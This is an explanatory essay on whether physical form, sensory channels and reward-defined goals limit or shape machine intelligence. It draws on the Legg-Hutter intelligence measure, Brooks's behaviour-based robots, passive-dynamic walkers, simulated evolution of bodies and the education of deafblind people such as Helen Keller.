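# How bodies, senses and goals shape machine intelligence

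## What is meant by intelligence, body, senses and goals

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in physical form, in the data they receive and in what their makers train them to achieve. A chatbot has no body. It receives and produces text, and its training favours answers that people prefer. A warehouse robot has wheels, an arm and a few cameras, and it succeeds when boxes end up on the right shelves. A trading program receives prices and sends orders to buy and sell, and its owners judge it by its account balance. Researchers disagree about whether these differences limit how intelligent each system could become, or only affect what each is good at.

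General intelligence is the ability to reach goals across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program that can beat every human player may still have almost no general intelligence. A sensory channel is any route by which data reaches a system, such as a camera or a price feed. Channels differ in bandwidth, the amount of data they carry per second, but bandwidth is a poor guide to usefulness. A camera pointed at a wall delivers far more data than a price feed, but a trader can't use any of it. A system's sensory breadth is the number and variety of its channels.

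"Embodiment" has no settled meaning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, counts a system as embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them and gets feedback through a body with physical constraints. The body can be simulated. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) reserves the word for spatial presence in the physical world. A virtual dog that learns to walk in a physics simulator is therefore embodied by the first definition but not by the second, and some of the disagreement over bodies is about what the word means. The cases that follow use the first, wider definition.

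### Three claims about bodies and senses

Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one: that a system needs a body or senses to be intelligent, that a body or senses help it learn, and that they determine what kind of intelligence it develops. One can accept any of these claims and reject the other two.

The boldest claim is that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not enough for it. Fellous and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, based largely on the fact that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent are people and other animals, all of which have bodies. This support is thin, because those animals also share a chemistry and an ancestry, and a list of examples cannot show which of the shared features are necessary for intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer who doubts that current methods will produce general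 intelligence, grants that human intelligence is a sample of one, and proposes asking of each supposed requirement whether any general intelligence would need it or whether humans merely happen to have it.

Ma and Narayanan think that the body fails this test. They imagine a language model on a server that browses the internet, writes its own tools, keeps notes in files and has instructions to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It might sell bug fixes or small programs, track which work pays best, and do more of that. Nothing in the task seems to require a body. However, the agent relies on a cooperative human to move the money and to get past websites that block bots, so a sceptic could fairly reply that it is using that person's body. They think the agent does need grounding, a connection between its internal symbols and the things they stand for.

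The claim about learning is more modest. As Fellous and colleagues describe, an agent that can move about and change its surroundings gathers its own experience, finds out what its actions lead to, and can build a model of the world in which to try out plans. Someone who rejects the necessity claim can still accept this one. Ma and Narayanan, for example, expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world is hard to build. In *Does thought require sensory grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) also separates the two claims. He argues that a being with no senses could think, and then asks how far sense-like input could boost a language model's performance.

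Another claim is that the body shapes what kind of intelligence an agent has. *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (Shapiro, 2007) describes a school of cognitive science that stresses the body's significance in "how and what the organism thinks". This claim is stronger if the body is part of the thinking than if it is only a cause of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, critics of the school accept only that the body is a cause. Even the weaker claim allows for minds very unlike ours. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes the position that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the human body, but that the general notion of intelligence should also cover agents with other bodies or with none.

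Each claim needs different evidence. A single generally intelligent system without a body would refute the claim that a body is necessary, but not the claim about learning. To test the claim about learning, a researcher has to compare two learners that differ only in a body or a sensory channel, and measure how much data or time each needs to reach the same level. To test the claim about kind, a researcher has to compare which tasks each system does well and which mistakes it makes, because overall scores are of little use here.

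### Observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning is a way to give a machine goals. The learning system is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. The agent receives an observation from the environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the cycle repeats. Training increases the reward. For the trading program, the observation is the latest prices, the action is an order, and the reward might be the change in the account's value.

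In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is both coins, worth a dollar, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in only 32 percent, so an agent that learns from what it has seen will switch to guessing two.

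In a narrow sense, every agent in this scheme has the same goal, to collect reward. In a broader sense, its goal can be almost anything, because the environment's designer decides what earns reward, such as winning at chess, stacking boxes or making money. Legg and Hutter compare this to training a dog, which always works for treats but learns whatever trick the trainer picks. They require a goal because an agent with nothing to achieve would give no outward sign of its intelligence. They do not require the agent to feel anything. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give the example of chess programs, which pursue a goal effectively without being conscious.

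The loop simplifies matters by placing the reward in the environment, whereas in animals it arises inside the body, as pain does when a hand touches something hot. Legg and Hutter admit that a separate goal system between agent and environment would be more accurate. They keep the reward outside the agent's control because an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever.

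### A measure that assumes no body

Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and boiled them down to one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects on average in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

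K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while no short program can reproduce a trillion random digits. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of program length. The formula's result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

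The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. Agents that expect the simpler pattern score higher under this weighting.

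Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a complicated one with 10. Their weights would be 2^(−3), or 0.125, and 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets 0.6 in the simple environment and only 0.2 in the complicated one scores about 0.075, 77 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess and could do nothing else, below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation. A program that could only trade would also score low, however much money it made.

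The measure has weaknesses, some of which its inventors point out. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test for it. K also depends on the programming language used to describe environments. If another language gave the complicated environment 3 bits and the simple one 10, the specialist would score 0.125 and the generalist about 0.026, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is itself simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

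The formula represents an action only as a symbol from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down. An observation is another symbol, such as cold, warm or hot, and the formula does not specify whether "hot" came from a fingertip, a thermometer or a line of text. For this reason, Legg and Hutter call the definition "very general" about sensors and actuators (the parts that act on the world). Their definition of intelligence does not require a body, so a system that only reads and writes could in principle score as high as any robot. Whether a learning system would ever reach such a score without a body is a separate question that depends on how systems learn.

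Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is set up to process input from the human sense organs, and they wonder whether people would score very highly on the measure, which covers the full range of possible environments. If their doubt is justified, human intelligence is itself partly specialised, and the body has helped to shape that specialisation.

### What a language model learns to do

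A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns in its main phase of training by predicting text. Given part of a written passage, such as "the kettle began to", the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually follows, perhaps "whistle". It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The model's guesses have no effect on what it reads next, so it takes no part in the loop of action and reward during this phase.

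A model trained only to predict also has no preference between outcomes. Ma and Narayanan observe that such a system learns which symbols tend to go together but doesn't sort them into good and bad. If it has read many rude replies and many helpful ones, it can continue in either style. Training by reward adds a preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of several answers is better, the developers convert these judgments into a reward, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because this training rewards good answers rather than matches to existing text, the model can learn to give an answer that nobody wrote. Its weights stay fixed after release. Fellous and colleagues contrast this with animals, which keep learning throughout their lives.

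### Turing's two starting points

Researchers have faced a choice between bodies and abstract tasks since the field began. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) ended his essay on whether machines can think by asking where researchers should begin if they wanted machines to compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. They could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that both should be tried.

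The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls an earlier paper in which Turing imagined replacing a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels, all controlled remotely by an immense computer. In the 1950 essay, though, Turing argued that a machine could be educated without legs or eyes. He gave the example of Helen Keller, the deafblind American author, and said that a pupil needs some means of two-way communication with the teacher.

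Turing thought that rewards and punishments alone were not enough to teach a machine, because the amount of information they give the pupil cannot exceed their number. His example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess. The coin game shows the same limit. A player who cannot see the coins, guesses one head and learns only that the guess was wrong cannot tell whether there were no heads or two. Turing concluded that a learning machine also needs "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher can give it instructions in some language.

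Chatbot makers taught machines English, as in Turing's second proposal, but from text alone and without the sense organs. The following cases vary the body, the senses and the goal in turn, starting with robots that Brooks designed to work without most of what Turing would have put in the computer.

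## Brooks's robots and bodies that do part of the work

Before Brooks, programmers usually gave a mobile robot a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. The sensors took a reading, one program turned it into a model of the room, another searched the model for a route, and a third sent the route to the motors. These programs worked on symbols, such as names for objects and the relations between them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that no part of such a system produces behaviour on its own, so its builders have to combine many parts before the robot does anything.

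Brooks also doubted that one description of a room could serve every purpose. In a classic planning puzzle, a monkey must work out how to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. That description doesn't help the program decide whether the bananas are rotten. A robot needs to see different things for different tasks, so he saw little point in a general-purpose vision system that describes a whole scene in symbols.

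His alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides a robot's control system by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and builders add new layers on top of ones that already work. Allen, the first robot of this kind, had three layers. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with nearer obstacles pushing harder, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The second picked a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third steered towards distant places. The lowest layer kept running while the others ran, so Allen could head for the far end of a room and avoid obstacles on the way without planning a route.

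### How Genghis walked

Such layers controlled Genghis, a six-legged walking robot about 35 centimetres long and a kilogram in weight. Each leg had two motors, one to swing it forward and back and one to lift it. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes the control system, a network of 57 simple programs called augmented finite state machines. Each machine stores a few numbers, has a timer, and changes state when a message arrives or the timer runs out. Brooks built the network in eight steps, adding new machines without altering the existing ones, and had a working robot at every step.

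The first step made Genghis stand. Two machines per leg, one for each motor, held the leg in a set position.

Walking took 20 more machines. Each leg had one that lifted it on receiving a trigger, one that swung it forward whenever it was up, and one that lowered it whenever it was up. A single shared machine added up how far forward or back all six legs were and, if the total was not zero, shifted the legs slightly to correct it. When a trigger reached the left front leg, for example, the leg rose and swung forward. The total was then too far forward, so the legs on the ground pushed back a little, which moved the body ahead. Then the raised leg came down. The last machine sent out the triggers, either to three legs at once every 1.2 seconds or to one leg at a time every 0.4 seconds.

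This version walked without sensing the ground and tipped badly on obstacles. Brooks then made six further additions:

| Addition | New machines | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Force balancing | 12 | Eases off a leg when the load on it gets too high, as when the foot lands on an obstacle |
| Leg lifting | 6 | Lifts a leg higher on the next step if it met resistance while swinging forward |
| Whiskers | 2 | Lift a front leg higher on the next step if a whisker touches something |
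| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | Switches off force balancing where it would make a steep tilt worse |
| Prowling | 2 | Blocks walking unless infrared sensors detect movement nearby |
| Steering | 1 | Shortens the backswing of the legs on one side, so that the robot turns towards the movement |

A new machine influences older ones by tapping into the wires between them. It can block the messages on a wire, as the prowling layer blocks the triggers for walking, or replace them with its own. Either effect lasts less than a tenth of a second unless the machine keeps sending messages, so the older behaviour returns almost as soon as the newer one stops.

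Brooks measured the benefit of two of the additions by having Genghis cross a five-centimetre obstacle while a sensor recorded its tilt. Force balancing cut the variation in forward and backward tilt (the standard deviation of the sensor's readings over 12 seconds) from 3.59 to 2.33, and adding pitch stabilisation cut it to 1.92. Variation in sideways tilt fell from 0.62 to 0.45 with force balancing and stayed about the same with pitch stabilisation. These figures come from one robot and one obstacle, but they show the walk becoming steadier as Brooks added layers. With all 57 machines running, Genghis could follow a slowly walking person, although no message in the network referred to a person or to following. The robot needed about one kilobyte of working memory and ten kilobytes for its programs.

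No part of Genghis learned. Brooks presented the sequence of additions as a hint of how evolution might build up a nervous system, but he chose each addition himself.

### The case against a central model

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* generalizes this way of building robots into the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. Brooks argued that a designer who accepts this no longer needs most of the traditional symbols, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description.

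Brooks's best illustration was Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. A laser system found a can and drove the robot until the arm was in front of the can, but it sent the arm no message about the can. The arm started to move when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. A person could therefore put a can in Herbert's hand, and the arm would draw back as if Herbert had found it. A robot that followed a stored plan would have needed some way to detect that the plan no longer applied.

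The title of Brooks's paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" answers a common complaint that robots like his could never do some harder task. Brooks replied that nobody faults a medical diagnosis program because it can't climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He admitted that this reply fit poorly with his own ambition to eventually explain all of intelligence. He asked only to be allowed, as symbolic AI had been, to work up to hard problems in stages.

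Brooks's 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation" argues that explicit models of the world get in the way at the level of simple creatures. Brooks rejected the traditional kinds of representation and explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models of the world. Many readers took him to mean that a robot should contain no representations at all. A 2020 retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later reply that this criticism is invalid.

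The robot Toto had such a model. When it came across a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a group of machines in its network was assigned to that landmark and formed links with the groups for neighboring landmarks. A user pressed a button to choose a destination, and activity spread from there through the links to the robot's current location. In effect Toto had a map, but not in a separate file that another program could read.

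### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people misjudge which tasks are difficult. Seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because humans are not yet very good at it.

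Brooks makes the same argument with a timeline. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, mammals 250 million and humans 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that language, expert knowledge and reason "are all rather simple" for a creature that can already move, sense and survive in a changing environment.

Brooks also considers the opposite reading of the evolutionary timeline, that progress may have sped up because evolution had produced symbols. In that case, AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He replies that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was fair evidence about the robots of 1990, but it can't settle which reading is right. In any case, the time a trait took to evolve is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Evolution does not work towards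 reasoning, and reasoning may have come late because few animals had a use for it.

Moravec's observation raises another problem for Brooks. It supports the view that movement is hard, but it counts against the view that movement has to come first, because programs that had never moved or seen anything played good checkers. Brooks could reply that these programs are narrow, and that their symbols have meaning only because a person connects them to the world. His argument would then rest on the need for grounding, with little support from the timeline.

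### Cog, and why the layers stopped short

In 1993 Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) moved from insectlike robots to a humanlike one called Cog. It had a head with cameras for eyes, a torso and arms, but no legs. The group reasoned that if the body shapes the mind, a machine with humanlike intelligence needs a humanlike body and has to deal with people. Over the following decade, they got Cog to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things it saw, turn a crank, play with a Slinky and detect faces. These were advances in robotics, but Cog never approached a small child's language or reasoning.

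Brooks had listed some of the obstacles in 1990. Nobody knew how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, how to combine information from several senses when a task required it, or how to automate the design of new behaviours and the connections between them. Without that automation, the architecture could grow only as fast as engineers could work out how each addition would affect everything below it.

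The design also made reasoning difficult. Reasoning often involves using a fact for a purpose other than the one it was gathered for. Herbert could pick up a can, but it stored nothing it could use to work out whether a can had been on a particular desk the day before. Its modules communicated only through the world, which does not keep a record of everything that has happened in it. The lack of explicit goals caused a similar difficulty, because a system has to represent two possible outcomes to compare them before acting. One could add memory and goals as further layers, but they would need access to what the other layers had detected, and the result would look increasingly like the central model Brooks had removed.

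The approach still had practical value. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a post on Brooks's recent writing, notes that Brooks went on to found several robotics companies, including iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Fast reflexes close to the motors are useful whatever system does the planning, which in many recent robots is a language model. Brooks's robots are evidence that insect-like competence needs very little central reasoning, but they did not show that reasoning develops out of such competence.

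### Legs that walk without a computer

Genghis needed a network of 32 machines to walk at all. Other engineers have asked how much of that work the legs could do alone. Toys that waddle down a ramp without a motor go back to at least 1888, and in the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer proposed that robot builders start from them, just as the Wright brothers had mastered gliders before they added an engine. McGeer's own walker had knees and two pairs of legs, an inner and an outer. Each pair moved together as one leg, which stopped the machine from falling sideways. It had no motor, sensor or computer. On a gentle slope, gravity replaced the energy that the machine lost each time a foot hit the ground, and the lengths and weights of the parts determined how the legs swung. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) calls the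 walker's motions "startlingly human-like". *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a later unpowered walker with only two legs.

These machines can't walk on level ground, where gravity doesn't push them along. Laboratories at Cornell, Delft and MIT therefore added small power sources to such designs. Collins, Ruina and colleagues report in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005) that the three resulting robots used less energy and less control than other powered robots and walked more naturally.

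The usual measure of a walker's efficiency is its cost of transport:

c = E / (W × d)

Here E is the energy used in joules, W is the walker's weight in newtons and d is the distance travelled in metres. The units cancel, so one can compare machines of any size. The Cornell robot weighed about 125 newtons (12.7 kilograms), walked at 0.44 metres per second and used 11 watts, or 11 joules per second. Its cost of transport was therefore 11 / (125 × 0.44), or 0.2. A person walking at a comfortable pace also has a cost of transport of about 0.2. The figure for Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, was 3.2, or 16 times as much.

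A narrower version of the measure counts only the mechanical work done at the joints, and leaves out whatever the motors, muscles or electronics waste. The 2004 manuscript by Collins and colleagues gives both:

| Walker | Cost of transport, all energy | Cost of transport, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Delft robot | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | about 1.6 |

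The Delft robot shows that a good body saves energy only if the motors don't waste it. It resembled McGeer's walker and did nearly as little mechanical work as the Cornell robot, but it ran on compressed gas and used more than six times as much energy overall. The comparison with Asimo is rougher. Collins and colleagues worked out Asimo's total energy use from its published weight, speed and battery capacity, then assumed that about half of the energy was lost in the motors and gears. Asimo could also climb stairs, step sideways and avoid obstacles, and Honda had designed its gait for stability and smoothness. Some of the extra energy went toward that versatility.

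The reduction in control was just as large. Asimo's computer constantly monitored and adjusted every joint. The Cornell robot's controller had 68 lines of code and received about 10 bits of sensor information per step, and the Delft robot's program had about 30 lines. The programs could be this short because the shape of the leg determined most of what a controller would otherwise have to calculate.

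The MIT robot shows how a body can make learning easier. It was a small waddling machine that could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked, and its controller initially sent the ankles no commands. Reinforcement learning on the physical robot then taught it to walk on the flat in 10 to 20 minutes. The learned controller was more stable than any the team could design by hand. However, a body is harder to change than a program. A leg whose weight and length suit one gait on flat ground doesn't help on stairs, and a software update can't change its weight or length.

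### Bodies evolved in simulation

People designed all of these bodies, and each was good at one thing. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) instead had a computer search for bodies, then tested whether the bodies it found were good for learning in general.

The simulated animals have a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, connected by motorised hinges. Left and right must match, which makes balancing easier. About 10^18 bodies fit these rules, and each run started with 576 random ones. A small neural network controlled each body and learned by reinforcement over 5 million steps of trial and error. The network's average reward at the end was the body's fitness score. The program then repeatedly drew four bodies at random, copied the fittest, and made a random change to the copy, such as an extra limb, a longer limb or a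 stiffer joint. The new body replaced the oldest one in the population. A run covered about 4,000 bodies over about ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

The offspring inherited its parent's body, but its controller started with random settings and had to learn from scratch. Any improvement from one generation to the next therefore had to come from the body.

The researchers evolved separate populations in three environments:

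- On flat terrain, the animal had to get as far forward as it could.
- On variable terrain, it had to do the same over hills, steps and rubble, which the program rearranged for every attempt.
- In the third environment, it had to push a box to a target across variable terrain.

For the first two environments, Gupta and colleagues give the reward at each moment as

r = v − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

where v is the animal's forward speed and ‖a‖² measures the size of the commands to its motors. The second term is a very small penalty for effort. The program left it out when it chose which bodies to copy, so evolution had no direct reason to favour bodies that saved energy. The researchers also ended an attempt whenever the animal's head dropped below half its starting height. Without this rule, almost all the animals fell over at once and slithered like snakes. Even in an experiment meant to leave the design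 open, the researchers' choices had a large effect on what evolved.

Two-legged, three-legged and four-legged animals all emerged, some with arms. On flat ground, some moved by continually falling forward, and others ran like lizards. On variable terrain, many had two front limbs to catch and steer themselves, while the flat-ground animals had only one. The box-pushing animals developed forward-reaching arms that worked like pincers.

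To compare the bodies, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best from each environment and gave each a fresh controller for eight new tasks. Four tested agility: running back and forth between two points, reaching a random target, crossing a field of obstacles and exploring an arena. Two tested stability, on a slope and in a bowl surrounded by bumps. The last two involved pushing a box along a slope and moving a ball to a target. Each body learned each task five times from different random starts.

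Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat bodies from flat terrain on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from variable terrain beat the flat-terrain bodies on five of the six agility and stability tasks, but were no better at moving objects. When the researchers cut the learning time to a fifth, the gaps widened, and both groups from the harder environments beat the flat-terrain group on all eight tasks. The harder environments had produced bodies that let a controller learn new movements faster.

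Learning also sped up within each environment. Over ten generations, the best lineages halved the time they needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In one lineage from flat terrain, the eighth-generation animal ended up twice as good as its first-generation ancestor, and matched the ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time. This is a form of the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who suggested over a century ago that behaviour which early generations have to learn can gradually become innate. Biologists had usually explained it by the danger of learning slowly, since an animal that takes too long to walk may die first. The simulation had no penalty for slow learning, because only the final score counted, but the faster learners still took over. The study's preprint claimed the first demonstration of the effect in evolving bodies. The published version drops the claim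 and credits earlier work on simulated soft robots, whose bodies and controllers changed along a fixed path rather than by learning from experience.

Gupta and colleagues explain the result by two physical properties, efficiency and passive stability. They measured efficiency as energy used per unit of weight and of reward, a variant of the cost of transport. They tested passive stability by switching off the motors and checking whether the animal stayed upright. Both improved over the generations, although neither counted towards a body's score. Within each generation, the more efficient bodies also learned faster and ended up with higher scores. This fits the evidence from the passive walkers, where a body that nearly walks by itself leaves the controller less to learn. But it is only a correlation, and showing that stability causes faster learning would require changing only a body's stability.

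It is also unclear what made the harder environments better. The box-pushers had to cross rough ground, steer and handle an object, so they faced more kinds of problem as well as harder ones. Some of the tests resembled what they had evolved to do, so it is unsurprising that animals with pincers were good at moving a ball. Their advantage on the agility tasks is more informative, because those tasks did not involve an object.

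### Designing body and controller together

An engineer using these results must decide how to divide effort between bodies and training. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022), another simulation study, compares evolution alone with evolution plus a learning period for each new robot. With learning, the robots took 8 generations to reach speeds that took 21 without it. They needed many more trials in total, but the approach makes sense for real robots because a new controller is far easier to make and test than a new body.

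When robots inherit controllers as well as bodies, it is harder to measure how much the body contributes to learning. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) reports an experiment in which offspring inherited both, and the researchers recorded how much each robot improved by learning. In a control experiment, they gave every newborn robot a random body but kept the inherited controller. The improvement from learning still grew over the generations, but more slowly. Some of the growth in the original experiment must therefore have come from the controllers and some from the bodies. Gupta and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting each controller from scratch.

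In these studies, a robot's body stays the same for its whole life. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) proposes an agent whose hardware would evolve while it updated its memory, chose its own tasks, predicted its environment, adapted to changes in its body and revised its own model. Changes in software would guide changes in the body, which would in turn change what the software had to learn. The controller would have to cope with these bodily changes, a design goal that the earlier experiments lacked. Building each new body would still be expensive, which is why most such research takes place in simulation. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), which proposes to combine robots with language models and stores of knowledge, cites Gupta and colleagues as support for learning through interaction with an environment. Their experiment is weaker support for that than it may seem, because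 all of their animals learned through interaction and the difference between them was in their bodies.

### Is faster movement learning a sign of general intelligence?

Gupta and colleagues call a body intelligent if it helps a controller learn new tasks faster and better. Their result is clear by that definition, but the definition leaves open where the intelligence is. Every controller used the same learning method and the same kind of network, so the learner was no better in one body than in another. A stable body gave it an easier problem. In the loop of observation and action, the controller receives sensor readings and sends motor commands, so the body is part of its environment. If the body and controller together count as the agent, then the agent did become better at reaching goals, though only where legs and arms are useful.

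All eight tasks were movement tasks in the same simulated physics. A body that makes it easier to balance on a slope encodes something about gravity, friction and the ground, which helps with any task that involves them. There is no reason to expect such a body to help with arithmetic or learning a language. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a suitable body helps an agent learn, but only for learning to move. It also shows that the body affects which skills come easily. It is no evidence that general intelligence requires a body, because the researchers did not compare their animals with a learner without one.

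Gupta and colleagues mention a possible indirect link. Some biologists have conjectured that once evolution has built a skill into the body, an animal has more capacity left to learn complex things, perhaps including imitation and language. The controllers in the 2021 experiment learned only movement tasks, but one could test a version of this conjecture by giving them a second task unrelated to movement and seeing whether those in better bodies learned it sooner.

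The effect of the harder environments may depend more on variety than on physical terrain. If so, a demanding software environment could have a similar effect on other skills. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed operating systems and databases as additional places to study complete agents. An agent there can act and observe the results, and its builders can run far more experiments than they could with a robot like Genghis.

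## People and animals with missing or rerouted senses

The simulated animals with evolved bodies all learned in the same way, so researchers could trace differences in their performance to their bodies. Blind and deafblind people allow a similar comparison for the senses, because they have human bodies and brains but fewer senses than most people. If general intelligence depended heavily on having many senses, blind and deafblind people should be able to reach far fewer kinds of goal. This comparison is rougher than the simulated one, because researchers did not choose who lost which sense or when, and could not hold everything else equal.

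### Language through the hand

Helen Keller, Turing's example of a pupil without eyes, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. For the next five years she communicated mostly through gestures she had worked out with her family. In 1887, when she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her palm with the finger positions of the manual alphabet. Keller at first copied the spellings as a game, without knowing that they named anything. In her autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), she writes that she realized they were names at a water pump, when Sullivan held one of her hands under the stream and spelled "water" into the other. She later read braille, followed speech by resting her fingers on the speaker's face, took a university degree and wrote books.

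Finger-spelling at five letters a second delivers fewer than 25 bits a second to the palm, since a choice among 26 letters carries at most 4.7 bits. Even a cheap camera delivers millions of bits a second. Finger-spelling was still enough for Keller to learn history and literature, because the words conveyed what other people had already seen, heard and thought.

Keller had nineteen months of sight and hearing before her illness, and she had begun to talk. She kept a sound for "water" afterward. Marie Heurtin, a French girl, was deafblind from birth. *Awakening to Life* (Meshcheryakov, 1974), a Soviet psychologist's book on teaching deafblind children, recounts that at nine she behaved "like a wild animal". A school for the deaf and then a school for the blind sent her away, and a mental hospital put her in an isolation ward. Specialist teachers then found that her brain was normal and that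 she could learn. Her senses were the same before and after the teaching, so their breadth cannot explain the change. Accounts of such children come mostly from their teachers, who had reason to stress how helpless their pupils had been.

Evidence from younger children also suggests that access to language matters a great deal. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* examined early words for things the children could not perceive. According to a summary from the International Congress of Infant Studies, all the children were more likely to produce words for things they could perceive, but deaf children who gained access to a usable language late produced fewer words than a combined group of hearing children and deaf children who had learned sign language early.

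### The dispute over the Zagorsk students

In 1963 a home for deafblind children opened in Zagorsk, near Moscow, under Meshcheryakov's supervision. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov joined the work four years later, according to the introduction to his long-unpublished text *On the Work of Meshcheryakov*. Four students from the home went on to study psychology at Moscow State University, and all graduated. Sorokin (2024), in *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist*, explains that the aim was to find out whether deafblind people could complete a full higher education, when only two were widely known to have done so.

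Ilyenkov drew a much larger conclusion, that a human personality is formed entirely by social life and owes nothing to genes. It mattered to this argument that the students had started from nothing, and Soviet publicity described them as deafblind from birth. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev say this was false. They report that all four had learned to speak before they lost their sight and hearing, and that two still had some hearing and the other two some sight. The students could travel around the city alone on public transport. Dubrovsky started the public criticism in the late 1970s, so he is a party to the dispute. Sorokin, writing in memory of one of the four, still maintains that the students confirmed the theories behind the school.

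Meshcheryakov is more candid in his book than the publicity was. He writes that deafblindness usually results from an illness, and he records that one younger pupil, Valery S., had some sight and a hearing loss of 85 to 95 decibels, which makes ordinary conversation inaudible but leaves some very loud sounds. This supports the general point that "deafblind" pupils often had some sight and hearing, but it doesn't establish how much the four graduates could see or hear.

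If the critics are right, the Zagorsk graduates tell us little about how much a person can learn through touch alone. They would still suggest that someone with badly damaged sight and hearing can earn a university degree, given early speech and good teaching. Keller's education is better evidence for touch because there is no similar dispute about her blindness and deafness.

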